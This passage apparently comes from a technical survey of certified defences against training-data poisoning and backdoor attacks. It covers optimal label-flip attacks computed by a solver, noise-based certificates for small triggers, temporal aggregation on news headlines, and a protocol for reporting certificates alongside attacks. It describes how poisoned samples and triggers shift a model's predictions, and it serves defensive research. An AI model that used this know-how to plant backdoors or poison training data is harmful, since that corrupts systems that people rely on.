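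They write the attack, the training run and the test as one optimisation problem. For each training sample, a variable equals 1 if the attacker alters the sample and 0 if not, and these variables add up to at most n. Further constraints reproduce every training step in order:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − (α / batch size) × Σ gradients

where θ(t) are the model's parameters after step t and α is the learning rate. The last constraints apply the trained model to the test inputs and count its errors, which the solver tries to maximise. Because the parameters and the training data can both vary, the problem contains products of variables. It is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which standard solvers can handle if it is small.

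The solver produces attacks and certificates together. Every valid solution it finds is a poisoned dataset that causes the stated number of errors. The solver also relaxes the constraints to calculate an upper limit on the errors that any permitted dataset could cause, and this limit is a certificate. Suppose that after ten minutes the best attack causes 6 errors on 40 test inputs and the limit is 11. The worst case is then between 6 and 11 errors, inclusive. If the solver runs longer and both figures reach 8, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact.

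The experiments used a model with a single linear layer, with a time limit of one hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training samples | Test samples | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two flower species) | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Halfmoons (synthetic points) | 100 | 40 | 2, expanded to 9 |
| Diabetes (predicting disease progression) | 320 | 89 | 10 |

On Halfmoons, the distance between attack and certificate was zero for up to five label flips. From six flips onwards, the solver ran out of time, so some distance remained between the best attack it found and the certificate. The paper plots this distance but does not give its value. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six, which suggests how quickly the problem grows.

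Earlier certificates that track the possible range of each parameter guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues know the optimal attack for up to five flips, so in those cases the entire gap between the accuracy under attack and the accuracy guaranteed by the earlier certificates came from loose proofs. These tiny datasets are unfavourable to the earlier methods, whose designers tested them on larger ones.

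The exact results hold for one random initialisation and one order of the training samples, and an altered sample must keep its original place in that order. The experiments did not include voting ensembles. In principle, the method could compute how many altered images each base model withstands, which a white-box ensemble certificate needs. A partition of 50 images is smaller than any training set in the table, but image features usually have hundreds of dimensions, and the defender would have to solve many such problems for every test input.

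### Certificates for small triggers

A DPA certificate treats a poisoned image with one altered pixel the same as an image the attacker has replaced completely. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack more precisely, with four limits: how many training samples are altered, how far each sample's features can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move. The last limit covers the trigger in a backdoor attack.

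This defence extends bagging. The defender adds random noise to each base model's random training subsample and to the copy of the test input that the model classifies. The noise makes slightly altered images hard to distinguish from the originals, so a subsample that contains poison no longer automatically counts as a lost vote.

An f-divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest one for this purpose is total variation distance, which limits how much the probability of any event can change. If poisoning moves the distribution of everything a base model receives by at most τ, it can lower the winner's expected vote share by at most τ and raise a rival's by at most τ. The prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2τ. For subsamples of k drawn with replacement and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Rose and Oprea's bound is

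τ = Σ_s P(s) × δ( √(s·ε² + ε_test²) / σ )

where P(s) is the probability that a subsample contains s poisoned samples, ε and ε_test are the distances by which the attacker can move each training sample and the test input, and δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1, with Φ the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose 1 per cent of the training samples are poisoned, each subsample has 50 samples, σ is 1 and the attacker can move each poisoned sample by 0.5. About 39.5 per cent of subsamples then contain poison, so ordinary bagging requires a lead of 79 percentage points. The bound with noise requires only about 17 points, or about 47 if the attacker can also move the test input by 0.5. But noise makes the base models less accurate, which reduces the lead they achieve.

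In their experiments, Rose and Oprea considered backdoors that leave the labels unchanged and move each image by a distance of at most 1. On MNIST 1s and 7s, certified accuracy was still above 45 per cent with 2 per cent of the training set poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but does not subsample, gave only trivial guarantees when more than 0.5 per cent of the training set was poisoned.

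If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one greyscale pixel from white to black. A black square of 16 by 16 pixels can require a distance of 16. Guarantees of this size cover triggers like Wang and Feizi's single pixel but not their large square. On the full MNIST, the advantage over plain bagging against attacks without a trigger had almost disappeared once the attacker could move each image by a distance of 2.

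The framework covers altered samples but not inserted or deleted ones, and it counts each alteration as one change. It also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It is useful for this comparison mainly because a researcher can describe both the certificate and the attack by the same four limits.

### Common practice in evaluations

Most published evaluations of backdoor defences lack the information needed to compare a certificate with an attack. *SoK* found that about 65 per cent of the papers at AI conferences and 80 per cent at security conferences reported attack success rates, but only about 48 and 39 per cent reported clean accuracy. Only about 5 per cent reported running time, and about 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker. Nearly three-quarters of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about a fifth were tested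 on ImageNet.

The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using five attacks and about 15 defences. When they ran one backdoor attack ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore give a misleading success rate.

None of the tested defences was a voting ensemble, so the results are evidence about the field's habits, not about the quality of DPA. Because DPA's training is deterministic, a researcher who wants to measure variation across repeated runs has to change the hash function, the training seeds or the choice of poisoned samples.

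### Measuring attacks in months

All the budgets so far limit the number of poisoned samples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi argue that this number is often a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Someone who can post one poisoned page can usually post a thousand, and one person can pose as many users. But nobody can post a page on a date that has already passed, and data collectors often know when each sample appeared.

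They therefore propose two other measures. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. If collection ends in December and the attacker is active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two, counting the first and last months. The attacker may delay a clean sample by blocking it and submitting it again later, but cannot give any sample a date outside the period of the attack.

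Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one base model per month and lets the latest k models vote. If each model uses only its own month's data, an attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the latest τ models. The prediction is safe if, among the older models,

votes for the winner ≥ votes for the rival + τ + t

for every rival. With 24 models and an attack that began 8 months ago, 16 models are clean. If 13 of them vote "politics" and 3 vote "travel", the prediction is safe, because 13 is more than 3 + 8 even if "travel" wins ties. For duration, the defender has to check every block of τ consecutive months, since the attack could have happened at any time.

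Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. The base models were linear classifiers on features from a pre-trained language model. With 24 monthly models, the certificates protected a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell little from the baseline of 54.09 per cent.

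An average month had 2,703 headlines, so an eight-month attack could poison more than 21,000 and still be covered by such a certificate. For the same ensemble of 24 voting models, a certificate can cover at most 12 poisoned headlines if it limits their number, but tens of thousands if it limits their dates.

The time limit also cannot exceed k/2, which is 12 months here. An attacker who placed one poisoned headline in each of 13 months would exceed both limits with only 13 samples. Wang and Feizi suggest combining the measures, which would suit defenders who can rule out attacks that are both large and long.

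### A protocol for reporting both figures

The following steps would make a certificate and an attack result comparable:

1. State what the attacker can insert, delete, alter or relabel, and convert the attack into the certificate's unit. Give the number of changes as well as the percentage of the training set. If the samples have dates, add the earliness and duration.
2. Evaluate the certificate and the attack on the same ensemble and the same test inputs. For a backdoor, compute the certificate on inputs that carry the trigger.
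3. Report clean accuracy for the ensemble and for a single model, without any poison, and check whether the loss falls mainly on unusual sub-populations.
4. Give individual certificates if the attacker has one target, and a collective certificate if one poisoned dataset has to work on many inputs. Use a white-box certificate where one exists.
5. Test budgets from just above the certificate up to the point where the attack succeeds. Run the same attack on a single model, include an adaptive attack that knows the hash function, and repeat the experiment with different seeds and hashes.
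6. Report the share of predictions that changed and the accuracy under attack alongside the attack success rate.
7. For each target, list the certificate and the smallest attack that succeeded, which together bound the true threshold. List the largest attack that failed separately.
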